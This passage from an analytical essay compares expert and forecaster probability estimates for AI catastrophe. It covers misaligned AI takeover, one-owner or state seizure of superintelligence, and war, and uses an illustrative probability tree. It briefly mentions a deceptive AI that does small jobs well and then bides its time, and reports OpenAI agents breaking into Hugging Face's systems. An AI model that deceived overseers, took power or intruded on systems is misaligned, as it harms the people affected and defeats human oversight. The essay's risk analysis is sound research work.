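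The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", but individual researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a share of 70% or more, while 96% of researchers gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about dice).

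These shares apply only if a catastrophe has happened, so they can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts figures. If the overall risk is 10% and war makes up a tenth of it, the chance of a catastrophic war is 1%. This estimate is very rough because it combines the answers of two different groups of people.

The three misalignment scenarios together received a median of 50%, so even among people who worked on AI safety, a typical respondent put about half the danger elsewhere. Most (69%) had also lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since entering the field. Some may have done so because they came to expect another disaster first, rather than because they found its logic less convincing. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and many respondents may think differently now.

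"Misuse" could be by a founder, a head of state or a terrorist group, so the survey doesn't separate single-owner control from state seizure. A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a similar limitation. It asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second with 23.5%, but that category covers both companies and governments. The percentages also don't measure how likely the experts thought each risk was, since people can reasonably worry most about something improbable but terrible.

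The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most of them thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society, but 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. A person can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of a bad one.

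### Forecasters and insiders

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at assigning probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also asks superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events in fields such as politics and economics. In a tournament it held in 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

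The superforecasters' record may not carry over to AI. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but they may not have underestimated the danger by the same amount.

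In late spring 2026, the institute again asked about a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The article itself argues that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high. Using a death toll makes the forecasting question clear, but it excludes a bloodless takeover like the one in Kastner's story.

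Several people who have worked at frontier developers give much higher figures. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks extinction within the next decade is more than 10% likely. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

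That condition makes Williams's figure hard to compare with the others. If he thought there was an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would prevent the disaster, his overall estimate would be 14%. Irving's statement gives no time frame, while Hubinger's covers ten years.

These people are also unlikely to be typical. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with Irving and other current and former laboratory staff. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and called that absurdly high.

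In a February 2026 survey, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, more than twice the AI Impacts median. A similar gap between specialists in speculative questions and other researchers appeared in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2014 survey of experts, in which philosophers of AI and people in similar fields gave about 20% and technical researchers about 7%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. People who study a danger full time may understand it better, but many chose the work because they were already worried, and these explanations can't be separated using survey results alone.

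Estimates of 10% turn up suspiciously often. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed reasonable, but he also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Perhaps people often use 10% to mean little more than "unlikely, but too serious to ignore".

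Language models give the same answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. It cautions that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes the published surveys. Human experts may also agree partly because they have read those surveys.

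In July 2025 the news site Decrypt also rated individual scenarios, giving the paperclip scenario 5% and a lone owner 15%. It used no method to reach these numbers, so nobody can check them or learn why they differ from other ratings.

| Estimate | Indifferent goals | Single owner | State seizure | War between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5% by 2070, later over 10% | Left out | Left out | Left out |
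| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | About half of all AI catastrophe | Part of "misuse" | Part of "misuse" | 10–12.5% of all AI catastrophe |
| AI Impacts | Included, without a separate figure | Unclear | Unclear | Only if it is as bad as extinction |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Only if enough people die | Only if enough people die | Only if enough people die | If AI causes it and enough people die |
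| AI Futures Project | Not in this estimate | 2–20%, for a chief executive, if AI does not take over | Left out | Left out |

None of these sources gives a separate probability for government seizure. This is strange, because officials in both America and China have already put pressure on developers, and a seizure needs less new technology than most of the other futures. It also has the best historical precedents. Part of the reason may be that researchers who study existential risk usually ask about extinction or permanent ruin, and a government seizure could cause neither.

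### An example with invented numbers

A simple probability tree can show how making one of the four futures more likely leaves less probability for the others. The numbers in this tree are invented and are not estimates.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that one project gets a decisive lead and, if one does, a 50% chance that its makers control their system. If they don't, the system pursues an indifferent goal, so the probability of that future is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If they do, suppose a government ends up in command twice as often as a private owner. The probability is then 10% for government seizure and 5% for a single owner. In the remaining 70% of cases nobody has a decisive lead, and if one in ten of those leads to war, the probability of war is 7%.

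| Future | If a decisive lead is 30% likely | If it is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent goals | 15% | 30% |
| Government in command | 10% | 20% |
| Single owner | 5% | 10% |
| War between rivals | 7% | 4% |
| None of these | 63% | 36% |

When the chance of a lead doubles, war drops from third most likely to least likely. A single owner becomes more likely than war once the chance of a lead exceeds 37.5%. If that chance is below about 17%, war is the most likely of the four futures. Much of the disagreement about which future deserves most attention could therefore come from different views on self-improvement, even among people who agree about AI's goals and human ambition.

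Better alignment also changes the order of likelihood. With a 30% chance of a lead and an 80% chance that the makers control the system, the probability of indifferent goals falls to 6%, while government seizure rises to 16% and a single owner to 8%. The three still total 30%, because alignment in this tree affects only who gets the advantage.

The tree shows who gets control but not what they do with it, so the 37% total in the first column isn't the chance of disaster. A government in command might run a lawful public project with good safeguards, and an owner might hand the system over to an elected body.

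Its worst omission is misaligned systems in a world where nobody has a decisive lead. Worlds without a decisive lead make up 70% of the first column, though superintelligence never arrives in some of them. If it arrived in all of them, its makers failed to control it half the time, and a fifth of those failures ended with AI taking over, that would add 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 7 percentage points to the 15% for indifferent goals. If a decisive lead were only 10% likely, these cases would add 9 points, while misaligned systems with a decisive lead would account for 5. A person who expects close competition therefore can't ignore misalignment, and Carlsmith was right not to make his argument depend on one system pulling ahead.

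In the tree, the chance of controlling the system also doesn't depend on the speed of progress. But a very fast intelligence explosion would make a decisive lead more likely and leave developers less time to solve alignment. If the chance of a lead rose to 60% and the chance of control fell to 30%, the probability would be 42% for indifferent goals, 12% for government seizure and 6% for a single owner. The tree doesn't include a slow loss of influence.

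### How one future could lead to another

A probability tree gives each world one ending, but one future can lead to another. Suppose governments seize a superintelligence in 10% of worlds, and a fifth of those seizures cause a war. If wars with other causes happen in another 7% of worlds, the probability of war is 9%. The probabilities of seizure and war then add up to 19%, but only 17% of worlds have either, because the 2% with both are counted twice.

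A coup could put a misaligned system in power, since a plotter can't be sure that his AI is loyal. He would also struggle to have people supervise it, because most would oppose the plot if they knew about it. If the system still obeyed him after he took power, a later AI takeover would be somewhat less likely than before.

It can be unclear which future has happened. If a dictator believes he is in charge but his AI is certain to replace him eventually, one forecaster might call this a human takeover and another an AI takeover. A well-designed survey would have separate questions about who takes power first and who holds it in the end.

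Fear of rivals, foreign or domestic, could lead to a government seizure. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as part of competition with China. A president who thought a company head was planning a coup might also take over the company, or put his allies in charge of supervising it.

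A seizure could in turn provoke an attack. While a company owns the most capable system, a foreign government can hope that the company will mostly sell software. Once soldiers guard the data centre and the research becomes secret, that government has more reason to see the system as a weapon and less information about how far the work has got. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

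War could also delay superintelligence. If fighting over Taiwan destroyed its chip factories, every developer might lose years of progress. Several futures would then become less likely for a while, though the war itself would be terrible. Or the war might leave the winner with the only working AI industry, and so with a decisive lead that nobody had before.

Because these futures are connected, preventing one can make another more likely. Merging all the companies might reduce the probability of a single owner in the tree from 5% to 2% but raise that of a government seizure from 10% to 15%. Other measures help against several dangers at once. An auditor who can inspect a model's training might find a hidden loyalty or an unintended goal, whether a company or a government runs the project.

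### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt all four futures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people remained in control of them. They treat inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting them as separate stages. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital has to test it, retrain staff and reorganise work before relying on it. Rules and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and jobs.

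If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a company with much better software would gain power slowly, and its rivals and government would have time to respond. They also distinguish intelligence from power, since a clever system can do little until somebody gives it money, machines or authority. On racing, they point out that self-driving car companies with poor safety records have lost ground to more careful ones. OpenAI's pauses after its accidents in 2026 fit this argument fairly well.

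Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give a paperclip-making AI control of a factory, because a system that took its instructions so literally would have failed at many smaller jobs first. This is a good argument against fearing a clumsy system, but a deceptive one would do the small jobs well and wait. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that kind of deception speculative, and expect developers to treat it as an engineering problem they can check for before release.

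They had already argued in July 2024 that probability estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth from past impacts and the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable records or laws for extinction caused by AI. This criticism applies to nearly every figure in this field. Governments still have to decide how cautious to be, and a law that assumes the risk is negligible also relies on a guess. Carlsmith observes that our actions often amount to bets about the future even when we make no forecast.

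In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay, defending it against the charge that AI is spreading too fast to be normal. They said that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable, and that hundreds of millions of people can try a chatbot long before organisations change how they work. That November, they wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project, who disagree with them about nearly everything important. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger form of AGI, and that the world would not be normal if developers built and deployed such a system in the next few years.

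The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. They can start using a new model the day they finish training it, and they can automate their own research without waiting for other institutions to adopt it. Hacking doesn't depend on the target adopting AI either, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without anybody there deciding to use them. But the attack lasted only days, and investigations, new controls and pauses followed, much as they do after accidents with other technologies.

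People who doubt superintelligence can still expect serious harm from AI. Amadori and colleagues list extreme concentration of wealth and mass manipulation among the dangers that believers in the replacement doctrine take seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that strict controls on who may develop AI would concentrate power.

Their position mostly affects the first branch of the invented tree. If the chance of a decisive lead is 3% and war follows in only 1% of the remaining cases, the probabilities are 1.5% for indifferent goals, 1% for government seizure, 0.5% for a single owner and about 1% for war. The total is about 4%, down from 37%, even though the odds of controlling the leader's system haven't changed. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought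 they might be.
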